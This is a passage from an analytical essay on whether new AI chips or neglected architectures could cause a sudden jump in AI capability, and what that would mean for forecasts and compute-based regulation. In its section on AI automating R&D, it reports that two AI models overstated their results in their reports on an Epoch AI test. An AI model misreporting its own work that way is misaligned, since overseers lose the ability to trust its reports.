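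Copying is the larger economic problem. A developer pays for a digital training run once and spreads the cost over millions of users. A mortal machine could pass on its knowledge only by teaching each new machine to give similar answers. If that took even a thousandth of the original training effort per machine, teaching a million machines would take a thousand times the original effort. Digital copies can also learn from different data at the same time and then average their changes to the weights, which is how developers train large models on thousands of chips. In lectures since 2023, Hinton has argued that this ability to share may make digital intelligence superior to biological intelligence, despite its high energy use.

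## How suddenly a switch could happen

The fourth premise is that the change would come faster than forecasters and regulators could adjust. Otherwise it would not catch them unprepared, even if a much better design exists and someone can build a chip for it. The best evidence on this premise is the move of neural networks to GPUs between 2009 and 2012, the one clear case in which different hardware put a neglected design in the lead.

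### The move to GPUs

Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009) reported some of the first large speed-ups in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*. They trained deep belief networks, which learn patterns from unlabelled data, on a gaming card with 240 small cores. The card was 12 to 72 times faster than a dual-core CPU running well-optimised code. A network with 45 million weights processed a million examples in 29 minutes, compared with more than a day on the CPU. The gain was largest for big dense tables, while a variant with a separate small table for each patch of the image ran only about 10 times faster. The GPU was therefore better suited to dense multiplication from the start.

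A year later, *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2010) used a GPU to train large but otherwise old-fashioned networks with plain backpropagation. The error rate on a standard set of handwritten digits was 0.35%, compared with 0.70% for a smaller network of the same kind in 2003. The researchers considered it next to impossible to train such large networks on CPUs. In a follow-up, *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* (2011), they reported a GPU speedup of more than 50-fold and beat every earlier published method on the same digits.

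In the 2012 image-recognition contest, AlexNet's five best guesses didn't include the right label for 15.3% of the images, compared with 26.2% for the next-best entry. Training took five to six days on two gaming GPUs. With a 50-fold difference in speed, it would have taken about nine months on two ordinary processors.

Google had meanwhile shown that money could replace GPUs. Ranzato, Monga and colleagues (2012), in *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning*, trained a network with a billion connections for three days on 1,000 machines with 16,000 CPU cores. Coates, Huval and colleagues (2013), in *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems*, trained a very similar network in a couple of days on three servers and got similar results. (Hooker's account of this experiment mentions two CPU cores and four GPUs, but each of the three servers had eight cores and four GPUs.)

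Researchers were already reshaping networks to suit the GPU. Coates and colleagues had to change theirs because each neuron took input from only one patch of the image, which left most of the weight table zero. Their first code ran at 300 billion operations a second on GPUs capable of over a trillion. They then made whole blocks of neurons share a patch, which turned the work into a series of smaller dense multiplications and raised the speed to between 700 and 890 billion operations a second.

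The cost of training therefore fell suddenly, but ability did not rise to match. Coates and colleagues also trained a network with 11 billion weights on 16 servers, and its best neurons were slightly worse at recognising faces, bodies and cats than those of the 1.8-billion-weight network. AlexNet did bring a large improvement, with an error rate about 42% lower than its nearest rival's, although AI Impacts did not count it as a jump of ten years' progress. It also depended on 1.2 million labelled images as well as on GPUs.

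Anyone who followed the research had about three years' notice. In 2006, according to Peake, NVIDIA released its first GPU that could run general programs through its CUDA software. Raina and colleagues published their speed-ups in 2009, and AlexNet won in 2012. But the early results were a better guide to the hardware than to the winning design. Raina and colleagues expected GPUs to transform learning from unlabelled data, whereas AlexNet was a convolutional network that learned from labelled images.

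### From a design to a working chip

A chip for a neglected architecture, unlike the GPU, would have to be developed from scratch, which takes two to three years by Hooker's figures. OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeño, is a useful recent test of that range because the company had plenty of money, an experienced partner in Broadcom, and its own AI models to help.

The Jalapeño chip went from initial design to tape-out, when engineers send the finished design to the factory, in nine months, according to ANI's *OpenAI, Broadcom Launch Jalapeno AI Chip for LLM Inference* (2026). Roach's *‘This is how AI should be used’* (2026) says this is half the typical development time. But OpenAI began using its GPT-4o model on the design in early 2025, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI开始优化芯片“大脑”* (2026). The company had chips running in the laboratory by June 2026 and planned to start deploying them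 by the end of the year, nearly two years after the early design work, with large volumes to follow later.

Jalapeño was also an easy case because OpenAI designed it to run large language models, so the models, the programmers and the customer already existed. A chip for spiking or strictly sequential networks would have none of these. Its makers would need compilers and libraries, and then someone would have to train a competitive model before other companies had a reason to buy the chip. A digital chip could use the factories that now make GPUs, but optical or analogue devices made from unusual materials might need new production lines first.

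Jalapeño's gain is modest compared with that of Google's first TPU. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s 700W Jalapeño ASIC outpaces 1,400W Nvidia flagship GPU* cites OpenAI's figures of up to 1.9 times the throughput per kilowatt and 3.6 times lower latency than NVIDIA's best chip. Peake reports that the first TPU ran neural networks with 29 times the throughput and 80 times the energy efficiency of a CPU of its day. The TPU's gain was larger because it was competing with a general-purpose processor, while Jalapeño competes with a GPU that is already specialized for matrix multiplication. New chips for the transformer can't repeat the TPU's gain, and a chip for another architecture could do so only if that architecture had a large advantage of its own.

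### How the incumbent absorbs rival ideas

GPUs became matrix-multiplication machines because NVIDIA kept adopting what worked elsewhere. According to Peake's history of the company's chips, NVIDIA added its first matrix units in 2017, structured sparsity in 2020, 8-bit floating-point arithmetic in 2022 and 4-bit in 2024. None of these changed how people program the chips, so existing software kept working and customers could use each feature when it suited them. NVIDIA has also bought ideas it had not built, taking over Groq's team and technology in a deal that Peake puts at 20 billion dollars.

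When GPUs adopt a rival's idea, the gain is spread over several hardware generations. NVIDIA's 2:4 sparsity pattern is typical, since the company adopted only the part of sparsity that suited its matrix units. A rival with a good idea therefore has only a few years before GPUs offer some of the same benefit with far better software. Ideas that conflict with the GPU's basic design, such as spiking, are harder to adopt in pieces.

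However, NVIDIA could also speed up a switch by adding circuits for a neglected architecture to its own chips. It releases a new generation about every two years and already has the customers, programmers and factory capacity. Most new accelerators could have the circuits one generation after NVIDIA decided to add them, whereas a start-up might spend years getting into its first large data centres.

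### How fast the fleet changes

New chips start as a tiny share of the world's total. If a share s of all AI chips is new, and each new chip does g times as much useful work as an old one, then

total capacity = (1 − s) + s × g

compared with 1 before the change. With 1% of the chips new and each 100 times better, the total is 0.99 + 1, or about 2. A hundredfold breakthrough would then only double the world's capacity, which is less than ordinary purchases add in a year.

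This is reassuring only while the share stays small, and AI fleets turn over quickly. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026), Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each year has grown 2.5-fold annually since 2024. At that rate, if the latest year's sales are 1, earlier years' sales were 0.4, 0.16 and so on, for a total of about 1.67. The latest year's chips therefore make up about 60% of all the capacity ever sold. Their share of the capacity still in use is slightly higher, because sales grew faster before 2024 and some old chips have been scrapped.

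The table shows what a new chip would do to total capacity after a year, depending on how much of that year's sales it replaced:

| Share of the year's sales | Share of all chips | Total if new chips are 5 times better | Total if new chips are 100 times better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | 1% | 1.04 times | 2 times |
| 10% | 6% | 1.2 times | 6.9 times |
| 50% | 30% | 2.2 times | 31 times |
| 100% | 60% | 3.4 times | 60 times |

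No chip has gone from nothing to half of the market in a year, so the second row is a more realistic fast start. Even there, a hundredfold gain would raise total capacity nearly sevenfold, equivalent to about nine extra months of growth in effective compute. A fivefold gain, which is closer to what perfect sparse hardware might offer, would make little difference. The rapid turnover of chips also depends on booming sales. If sales stayed level for a year, that year's chips would be 38% of the total instead of 60%.

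A single developer trains the most capable model, though, usually on chips that are close together, so that developer's capacity matters rather than the world total. If one company owned the first 1% of chips and they were 100 times better at training, it would have about as much useful capacity as everyone else combined. The average would double, but the largest possible training run might grow by far more. This matters less for the chips now closest to the market, since Jalapeño, NorthPole and the optical processors are for inference. Faster inference makes a model cheaper to use, but it helps training only where the model has to generate its own practice material.

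### Whether AI can remove the delays

A shortage of engineers has caused much of the delay so far, but AI now does part of their work, especially in software.

*Automatic Model-Hardware Co-Adaptation for Heterogeneous AI Accelerators* (Chen, Mi and colleagues, 2026) describes MetaInfer, a system of AI agents that gets new models running on older or unfamiliar chips. The agents read the model's code and the chip's software, write whatever is missing, check the results against reference outputs and then look for the slowest steps. In one case, they moved DeepSeek V4 Flash to the K100AI, an accelerator from the Chinese firm Hygon that does not use CUDA. Once a correct version was running, they made it generate text 2.65 times faster for a single user with a long context and 1.81 times faster for eight users with a shorter one.

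These speed-ups are measured against the agents' own first working version, so we can't tell how close the agents came to what a good engineer would achieve. The agents also had a head start, because Hygon had already adapted the serving software for a newer card. On an older NVIDIA chip, where public code for the same model already existed, the agents fixed a memory failure and reduced the time per token by about 7% on average, but increased the wait for the first token by about 5%.

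MetaInfer's rules forbid the agents from changing the model's structure or weights. Agents of this kind therefore help new chips run transformers, which makes it easier to switch from NVIDIA while keeping the dominant architecture. They could also help a neglected architecture run on GPUs. Linear attention went years without fast code, and an agent that could write such code in days would remove the handicap caused by bad software, though not the delay caused by having to finish one step before starting the next.

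AI has also begun to design circuits. In November 2026 OpenAI described how its models had improved the arithmetic units in Jalapeño. According to 凤凰网, the changes reduced the area of the vector units by about 13% and of the matrix units by about 10%. In one multiplier, the models removed about 15% of the area and cut the delay from two clock cycles to one. In parts of AMD's leading GPU, they improved a combined measure of power, speed and area by up to 14%, which OpenAI says was about a year's progress in under five months. These gains are valuable to a chip company but small compared with the 16-fold gap that holds back architectures that run outside the matrix units. They also go first to the established chips, so if anything they strengthen the transformer's position.

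In August 2026 Architect Labs, an American start-up, announced an AI accelerator called Redwood. Two people wrote the specification, and the company's AI system designed and checked the chip in under two weeks. Redwood runs models on an FPGA, a chip that engineers can reconfigure after manufacture and often use for prototypes. That shows that the design works, but not how it would perform as a purpose-built chip.

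For its next project, the company gave its agents no starting architecture, and they worked on the instruction set, compiler and circuits together. Architect Labs' *Introducing Frostbite* (2026) describes a general-purpose processor built around interaction nets, which represent a program as a graph and compute by rewriting connected pairs of nodes. No two of these pairs overlap, so the chip can rewrite them in any order or all at once and get the same answer. Placing five queens on a small chessboard, for example, takes 3,183 rewrites, but the longest chain of dependent rewrites has only 262 steps. On average, about twelve rewrites can therefore run at once, without the programmer having to arrange it.

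Architect Labs reports 4.59 times the performance per watt of a modern CPU core across 25 test programs. Downing (2026), in *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims*, notes that this result was obtained before manufacture and that the comparison was with an in-order core, a simpler type than the cores in most servers. On the 15 programs that the agents had not used for tuning, the gain was 3.83 times, which implies about six times on the other ten. People chose all 25 programs, as TechSpot's *AI agents design new CPU architecture that's over 4x more efficient* (2026) notes, and the company shrank some standard tests 64-fold to make them practical. A processor that keeps its data in small local memories may well look better on small problems.

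Frostbite is not an AI accelerator, and its efficiency is only a projection until someone builds it, but how it was designed matters here. Co-adaptation persists partly because nobody can afford to design a chip, an instruction set and a compiler for an idea without users. If agents can do all three in a few months, many more unusual pairs of chip and architecture become worth trying. *CHIA* (Cui, Hermida-Rivera and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence that agents' designs can be reliable. Agents in its system improved an open-source processor, which then ran a standard test suite of more than 25 trillion instructions without a failure. The paper adds that most earlier work of this kind was isolated demonstrations on small problems.

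AI helps much less with the stages after design. A factory still needs months to make a chip, and engineers have to test it, build servers around it and install them. If AI had cut Jalapeño's nine months of design to one day, the project would still have taken about a year. Cheaper design would lead to more attempts, but each successful one would still take a year or more to reach large data centres.

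Someone also has to invent the better architecture. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Epoch AI, October 2026) tested a related ability by asking two models to find a training method as good as a recent human one that neither had encountered. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both models' reports overstated their results. Two newer models that had already encountered the method did better but still fell short of it. This is a single task, and models improve so quickly that the result may not hold for long. In autumn 2026, though, AI was much better at making a known design run fast than at finding a new one.

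### Designs that already run on GPUs

All these delays apply to a design that needs a new chip. If a design runs well on installed GPUs, developers can download the code and start training. No new hardware has to be made, so all of those GPUs are available from the first day.

DeepSeek and Alibaba both released models with lookup tables within a year of the Engram paper, but the tables saved too little computation to overturn anyone's forecast. A technique that cut computation tenfold would probably spread faster, because every developer would have a reason to drop other work and adopt it. The main delay would be training new models, which takes months, or less if engineers can convert an existing model, as the SpikingBrain team did.

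A design like this would run on the same machines, so it would not be a hardware shift. The trends would not cover it either, because it would get much more out of the installed chips than anyone had thought possible.

Many cases would fall between the two. A design might need 100 times fewer operations than a transformer but run at 2% utilisation on a GPU, against the transformer's 40%. It would already be 5 times faster on installed chips. Developers would adopt it, manufacturers would see the demand, and a suitable chip could later make it another 20 times faster. The first gain would arrive within months and give a couple of years' warning of the second.

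The same arithmetic limits how large a gain can stay hidden until a new chip appears. A hundredfold saving in operations would be no use on a GPU only if the design's utilisation were below 0.4%. A strictly sequential recurrent layer can run at about 0.3% when it processes one text at a time, but most designs that use the GPU's ordinary circuits do considerably better. A hundredfold saving would therefore usually show up on a GPU, at least in small tests. Analogue and optical machines are an exception, because their advantage is that each operation takes less energy, which can't show up on any GPU.

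### Could a much better design still be undiscovered?

Of the serious predictions, Steve Byrnes's involves the most sudden change. He expects human-level AI to come from a learning method closer to the brain's than to that of today's language models. He guesses that it would need about as much hardware as one gaming GPU, for both training and use. He thinks progress towards it depends on researchers who experiment with toy models, so the decisive step might come from a small group that few people are watching.

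If he is right about the hardware, the fleet would impose no limit. Even on Carlsmith's much higher middle estimate of the brain's computation, 1,000 H100s, a number many companies own, could do as many operations in 18 days at 40% utilisation as a brain does in its first 20 years.

The usual argument against a sudden switch is associated with Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop training from human feedback. When a discovery would be worth a fortune, many people look for it, so it seldom goes unnoticed for years and then appears complete. Byrnes accepts that such cases are rare, but his examples include wheeled suitcases, Bitcoin, a new shape of baseball bat in 2025 and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions.

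Most of these examples come from fields, such as suitcase design, where few people were paid to search for improvements. The nuclear case is closer to AI in importance, but physicists discovered fission only in 1938 and tested a bomb in 1945, so the idea was not neglected for long. It does show that a breakthrough can develop in secret, which would leave outsiders with no warning even if insiders had years of it.

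A better reply is that researchers would probably find a weak form of the new method first. If it were useful for anything, developers would combine it with language models, and its benefits would show up gradually in the trend. Neural networks on GPUs developed in this way, progressing from recognizing digits in 2010 to recognizing photographs in 2012. Byrnes thinks the later steps could go much faster this time, because once researchers understood the brain's method in outline, they could use the vast existing neuroscience literature to fill in the details.

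They disagree mainly about whether a half-finished version would already be worth using. If it would, signs of it should appear before the large jump. If a brain-like learner does nothing valuable until nearly all its parts are in place, laboratories might ignore it until shortly before it overtook everything else. So far, the transformer's modern rivals fit Christiano's view better. Recurrent and hybrid designs have improved gradually, and companies have adopted the useful parts.

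The hardware lottery gives Byrnes's argument only limited support. It could explain why researchers overlooked a design that GPUs run badly, but not why nobody has found one that could train on a single gaming GPU, since any student could train it. Researchers have therefore had the best chance to find the designs that could spread overnight, and the least explored designs would have to wait for new hardware.

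## What a hardware shift would do to capability forecasts

Forecasters of AI capability usually start by projecting effective compute, the product of physical computation and algorithmic gains. They then use past models to estimate what a given amount of it can do. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a February 2026 post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, puts recent growth at 3.6-fold a year for physical computation and 3.0-fold for algorithms. Multiplied together, these rates give almost 11-fold annual growth in effective compute, close to the 12-fold that follows from Epoch AI's older figures.

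The second stage requires a measure of capability, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. Models without reasoning had improved by 6 points a year. If effective compute grew 12-fold a year throughout, each tenfold increase corresponded to about 6 points in the earlier period and 13 in the later one. The capability gained from a given increase in compute can therefore change by a factor of two without any change in hardware.

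A hardware shift can raise either factor of effective compute. An analogue chip that used less energy per operation would raise physical computation. A rival architecture that needed fewer operations would add to algorithmic gains, even if it was practical only on a new chip. In the earlier example, a new chip made a rival architecture 20 times faster than it was on a GPU, but only 5 times faster than the transformer. A forecaster who multiplied the 20-fold speed-up by the rival's fivefold saving in operations would wrongly predict a 100-fold gain.

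### Gains that are already in the trend

Many past hardware improvements favoured some architectures over others, and historical trends already include them. Epoch AI's survey of 47 accelerators from 2010 to 2023 tracked peak speed separately for each number format, including those that run on tensor cores. Moving from ordinary 32-bit arithmetic to 16-bit tensor cores gave about a tenfold gain on top of the usual improvement from one chip to the next. A forecast that extends the trend in the speed of chips developers actually used already includes this gain, so adding it separately would count it twice.

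The same applies to the next such feature. At Epoch AI's rate of 1.49-fold a year, performance per dollar rises 2.2-fold over a two-year chip generation. If NVIDIA doubled the speed of its next chip by adding better support for sparsity, the chip would be roughly on trend.

Gains from hardware can also be counted as algorithmic progress. Steve Byrnes gives two examples in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. In the first, a company buys more chips, and its utilisation falls from 60% to 40% because the larger number is harder to connect. Its engineers then restore utilisation to 60%, which they could reasonably call a 1.5-fold algorithmic improvement. But an estimate of the company's computation that multiplies its number of chips by a constant utilisation already includes that improvement. In the second, a new chip supports shorter numbers, and engineers adapt the training method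 to use them, which cuts costs 1.3-fold. That gain could be counted as hardware or algorithmic progress, but not both. Byrnes suspects that this kind of double counting explains part of a 2025 guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that algorithmic improvements were worth about fourfold a year.

Mixture of experts is harder to classify. Gundlach and colleagues count this change of architecture as an algorithmic gain, but developers chose large dense experts because GPUs run them well. If a forecast already includes this gain in its algorithmic trend, any added jump for "sparse computing" should count only what sparse hardware could save beyond mixture of experts.

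Forecasters can also miss a hardware gain altogether. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Jason Li of Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold, while its capacity for 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold. The first figure comes from an index, explained in Li's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026), that also accounts for memory and communication between chips. A forecast based only on operations would have missed a factor of about 1.8. New memory technology is likely to cause more errors of this sort, because it can make models much cheaper to run without increasing the number of operations chips can perform.

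### A simple model of a jump

Forecasters can model a hardware shift as a random event. Let p be the chance that it begins in any given year, s the number of years it takes to spread, and k the factor by which it multiplies effective compute once it has fully spread. If effective compute otherwise grows g-fold a year, a completed shift puts progress log(k)/log(g) years ahead of schedule.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a milestone requires 250,000 times today's effective compute. At 12-fold annual growth, it is five years away. Each year there is a 2% chance that a shift begins, and the shift multiplies effective compute by 100, spread evenly over two years on a logarithmic scale. Once complete, the shift has raised effective compute by as much as 1.9 years of ordinary growth would.

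The chance that no shift begins in the five years is 0.98<sup>5</sup>, or 90%. The median date is therefore still exactly five years away. But there is now a 6% chance of reaching the milestone within four years, which was impossible before, and a shift that began today would bring it forward to 3.1 years from now. The table varies p and k, with s at two years throughout:

| Yearly chance p | Size k | Chance a shift begins within 5 years | Chance of reaching the milestone within 4 years | Earliest date | Median date |
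|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10 | 10% | 0% | 4.1 years | 5 years |
| 2% | 100 | 10% | 6% | 3.1 years | 5 years |
| 2% | 10,000 | 10% | 7% | 1.8 years | 5 years |
| 10% | 100 | 41% | 27% | 3.1 years | 5 years |

A larger k makes the earliest date earlier but hardly changes the probability of an early arrival, which depends mostly on p. In the third row, the world reaches the milestone while the shift is still spreading, so a slower spread would delay the milestone.

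In a real forecast, the date without a shift is uncertain too. Suppose it follows a bell curve centred on five years, with a standard deviation of 1.5 years. With a 2% yearly chance of a 100-fold shift, the median moves forward by about six weeks, and the chance of reaching the milestone within three years rises from 9.1% to 10.5%. With a 10,000-fold shift, the median moves forward by about eight weeks and that chance rises to 12%. A forecaster who reports only a median date can safely leave out a shift this unlikely. Someone preparing for the earliest plausible dates would want to include it, though it would matter less than the forecast's ordinary uncertainty.

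### Why p is so uncertain

The only clear case of a hardware shift in AI is the move of neural networks to GPUs. Counting from 1986, when backpropagation became well known, that is one shift in about 40 years, or 2.5% a year. If shifts happen at random at a constant rate, this record is compatible with a yearly chance between 0.1% and 12% (a 90% interval). The transformer ran on machines that developers already had, so it isn't counted here. Including it would change the range to 0.9% to 16%.

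The uncertainty is wider still. The count starts from a method we know succeeded, and it can't include designs that would have won on machines nobody built. The rate has probably changed as well. Far more people now look for better architectures, and AI makes unusual chips cheaper to design, which should raise p. But a new architecture now has to beat a highly optimised combination of chip and architecture instead of a CPU.

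There is just as little evidence about k. Gundlach and colleagues traced most algorithmic progress to two changes, so there are few examples of large gains even in the history of algorithms. A forecaster has to estimate p and k mainly from engineering arguments about, for example, how much computation sparse hardware could skip.

### Gains that depend on scale

So far, this section has treated k as independent of the trend. In a 2026 analysis, Forethought argues that most past algorithmic gains depended on growing computation, which makes the two harder to separate. It uses an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' estimates, in which algorithms became 21,400 times more efficient between 2017 and 2025 as computing budgets grew, with efficiency doubling every 7 months. If every training run had stayed at 10<sup>18</sup> operations, the gain would have been 155-fold, with efficiency doubling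 every 13 months, and nearly all of it would have come from replacing LSTMs with transformers.

Progress might be slow if computation stopped growing. Effective compute would double every 13 months, or grow 1.9-fold a year, and the rate would be much lower without another invention like the transformer. A hardware shift would then stand out more, because a tenfold gain equals 3.6 years of progress at 1.9-fold annual growth, but less than a year at 12-fold.

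The same evidence also allows a more optimistic conclusion. Forethought describes a possibility in which each scale of computation has its own pool of useful algorithms, which researchers can find only once they have enough compute to experiment at that scale. If so, we can infer little about how many good ideas exist at 10<sup>32</sup> operations from the number found at 10<sup>18</sup>, or even 10<sup>27</sup>. Such ideas would also be easier to notice at large scale, because an algorithm with a threefold advantage today might have a hundredfold advantage later, which even a careless implementation would reveal.

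A hardware shift could also speed up algorithmic progress. If new chips made computation 100 times cheaper, developers could train at scales they would otherwise have reached years later, and might find algorithms that they could not have found at smaller scales. Effective compute would then keep rising faster than expected after the chips had spread, so a model that treats the shift as a one-time jump would underestimate its effect.

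Forethought's figures measure how well models predict text. It thinks that later stages of training, in which models practise on problems with checkable answers, probably gain from scale too, but finds no conclusive evidence of this. Existing data therefore can't show whether a fixed supply of chips would slow progress greatly or leave large discoveries still to be made, and Forethought doesn't claim to know.

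### Biological anchors and a change of paradigm

The best-known forecast of this kind is *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, which Ajeya Cotra wrote for Open Philanthropy in 2020. It estimated when developers would be able to afford the computation needed for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Her estimates of the computation needed ranged from about 10<sup>24</sup> operations, for what a brain does in a lifetime, to about 10<sup>41</sup>, for all the brains in evolutionary history. Estimates in between combined the size of the brain with the scaling of neural networks. Holden Karnofsky, then head of Open Philanthropy, wrote on his blog Cold Takes that he found this the most informative forecast available, despite its many uncertain assumptions.

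Cotra defined each compute requirement for 2020 algorithms and assumed it would fall smoothly, halving roughly every two to three years. She therefore included any paradigm change in this average rate rather than modeling it separately. Her low estimates do leave room for such a change, though she gave the lowest, the lifetime estimate, a weight of only 5%. A machine that needed only a human lifetime's worth of brain operations to train would have to learn far more efficiently than a transformer.

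Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, rejected this approach in a critique reviewed in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*. He expected people to build such an AI with methods that did not exist in 2020, so no one could use the brain's computation to estimate how much those methods would need. He joked that, by the same reasoning, one could predict human-level AI as soon as computers could draw 20 watts, because the brain uses 20 watts. His objection also applies to hardware, because a new machine and a new method could change the requirement by any amount.

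His point about unknown methods is sound, but the forecast went wrong mainly because it assumed algorithms would improve too slowly. Cotra's central date was around 2050. By 2026, Astral Codex Ten judged this about twenty years too late compared with newer forecasts, though it found her premises impressively accurate. She was nearly right about the growth of physical computation but far too low on algorithmic progress, and the same was true of a later model by Tom Davidson. A threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency compounds to 243-fold over five years, while halving the computation needed every two to three years gives a 3- to 6-fold gain. The difference is a factor of 40 to 80, more than most hardware gains measured on a language model. A wrong growth rate can therefore damage a forecast as much as a missed jump, even without a change of paradigm.

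Many later forecasters avoid the problem by extrapolating ability directly, using either the ECI or the time horizon measured by METR, a research group that tests AI systems. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. These trends include the effects of all past changes in hardware and algorithms, but forecasters can't use them to work out the effect of a new one. To add a shift, a forecaster still has to convert it into points, and the conversion rate changed by a factor of two in 2024.

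### Whether a break would be visible

Capability trends are noisy enough to hide a moderate jump. Epoch AI's trend for reasoning models, fitted to data up to June 2026, gave a central forecast of 168 for the next record on 12 November, with a 90% interval from 164.5 to 174. A single model had to beat the forecast by more than 6 points to land above the interval. At 14 points a year, 6 points is about five months of progress, or a threefold jump in effective compute. At the older rate of 6 points a year, it would take more than a tenfold jump, so the fivefold gain that perfect sparse hardware might bring could go unnoticed at first.

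Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, scored 174, at the edge of the interval. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, call the jump notable but stress that it is a single data point. The next few models matter more, because a lasting shift would keep them above the old line too. A single high score can also come from a company releasing one unusually good model early. GPT-4, released in March 2023, had what the July issue of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) called a "record run", and almost a year passed before Claude 3 Opus beat it by 0.3 points.

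The change in 2024 shows how long it can take to confirm a break. Epoch AI first reported a 90% acceleration in the ECI, beginning in April 2024, and a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon, beginning that October. The data included Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, so the analysis came at least 14 months after the first reasoning models. Developers already knew about those models. If a secret method or chip had caused the break, outsiders would have had only the scores as evidence.

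Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the break more thoroughly by fitting eight types of curve to early data on each of four measures and comparing how well they predicted the next six months. On three measures, separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best, showing a one-off jump followed by progress two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, based on coding tasks with few attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Curves that bend steadily upwards did almost as well in some cases, so the data don't clearly distinguish a sudden break from gradual acceleration.

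### Whether anyone could trace it to hardware

In 2024, models began to write out their reasoning, developers trained them more heavily by trial and error, and companies used more computation on each answer. The last of these depends partly on hardware. A chip that made text ten times cheaper to generate would let models reason for longer, and their higher scores would look much like the result of better training.

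In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd considered other explanations for a strong result from Anthropic's Mythos model earlier in 2026. The result might have been a fluke, since Anthropic had been behind on the ECI and might just have been catching up, or Anthropic might have increased its training computation by an unusually large amount. Any claim that new hardware had caused a jump would have to rule out both.

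Even investigators with inside access struggle to separate the causes of faster AI progress. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR's researchers spent 11 weeks examining data and interviewing staff at Anthropic. They estimated that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and was 1.4 times when they included other companies' models. They were confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), the researchers add that much of their evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders can't check the estimate because Anthropic removed from the public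 version most of the evidence the researchers had found most informative.

Outsiders often don't know which chips a model used. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* found no indication of the hardware used for at least 40% of top models. It also notes that Epoch AI's database of notable models lists training hardware for only 38% of its closed models, whose weights are not public. If several closed models suddenly beat the trend, the public record might not show whether they shared a new chip.

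### What would count as early evidence

Forecasters would do better to watch the design, the chip and the supply chain than capability scores, which would show a hardware shift late and leave its cause unclear. The first sign would probably be a rival architecture whose advantage over the transformer, counted in operations, grew steadily across several scales. Measurements from 10<sup>18</sup> to 10<sup>21</sup> operations, with both designs tuned at each scale and the result repeated by an independent team, would be strong evidence of a large k. An advantage at only one scale could be a fixed multiplier or the result of bad tuning. No modern recurrent network has shown a clearly growing advantage so far.

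This test would miss machines that use less energy per operation, such as optical processors. For those, and for any design that GPUs run badly, the evidence to look for is a trained model of useful size running on the new chip. Several billion parameters would be a reasonable minimum, because the largest energy savings have come from tasks that leave a GPU almost idle. The comparison should be with a GPU that serves many users at once and gives answers of the same quality. IBM's NorthPole came closest, but it ran an ordinary transformer. A chip that had also trained its model would be much stronger evidence, because it could affect the most capable models and not only the price of using them.

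Orders for volume production would show that the shift was about to spread. A manufacturer has to book factory capacity and memory months before delivery, and the amounts indicate whether the chip could make up 0.1% or 10% of a year's sales. Bogaart and colleagues already track such figures, and report that Broadcom, which produces Google's TPUs, doubled the computing power it shipped in TPUs from one quarter of 2026 to the next. A new design would probably grow more slowly at first, because the TPU was an established chip with a large customer. If large orders followed a convincing model, a forecaster could stop treating the shift as a small yearly chance and estimate its effect from the delivery schedule.

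## What a hardware shift would do to rules based on computing power

Several governments use computing power to decide which AI developers to regulate and which countries may buy advanced chips. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, explain why computing power is convenient to regulate. Anyone can copy data and algorithms, but chips are physical goods. Outsiders can detect the data centres that large training runs need, governments can withhold chips from buyers, and regulators can count the chips and their operations. Having few suppliers also helps, since TSMC in Taiwan makes most advanced AI chips and relies on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML produces.

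All of this is true of digital silicon chips as developers use them now. A hardware shift could make operations harder to count without making chips harder to withhold, or the reverse.

### What the laws count

A compute threshold is the number of training operations above which legal duties apply to a model or its developer. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations. The developer must then assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). California's 2025 law SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> "integer or floating-point operations". President Biden had used the same number and wording in a 2023 order, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025, which ended the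 federal reporting duty and left the threshold to the states.

Both laws count computation beyond the main training run. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that the AI Act also counts computation used for fine-tuning and generating synthetic data, and that there is no agreed standard for measuring training computation.

The AI Act defines a floating-point operation as one on numbers that a computer stores as an integer scaled by an exponent. Read literally, this leaves out integer arithmetic, which ordinary GPUs can already do. A court might well include it anyway, since a model is no less capable because its weights are whole numbers. The wording becomes harder to apply on less conventional machines:

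| Machine | What the chip does | Can anyone count operations? | "Floating-point" (EU) | "Integer or floating-point" (California) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital chip with integer weights | Ordinary arithmetic | Yes, exactly | No, if read literally | Yes |
| Spiking chip with integer weights | Adds a weight when a spike arrives | Yes, but the count varies with the input | No, if read literally | Yes |
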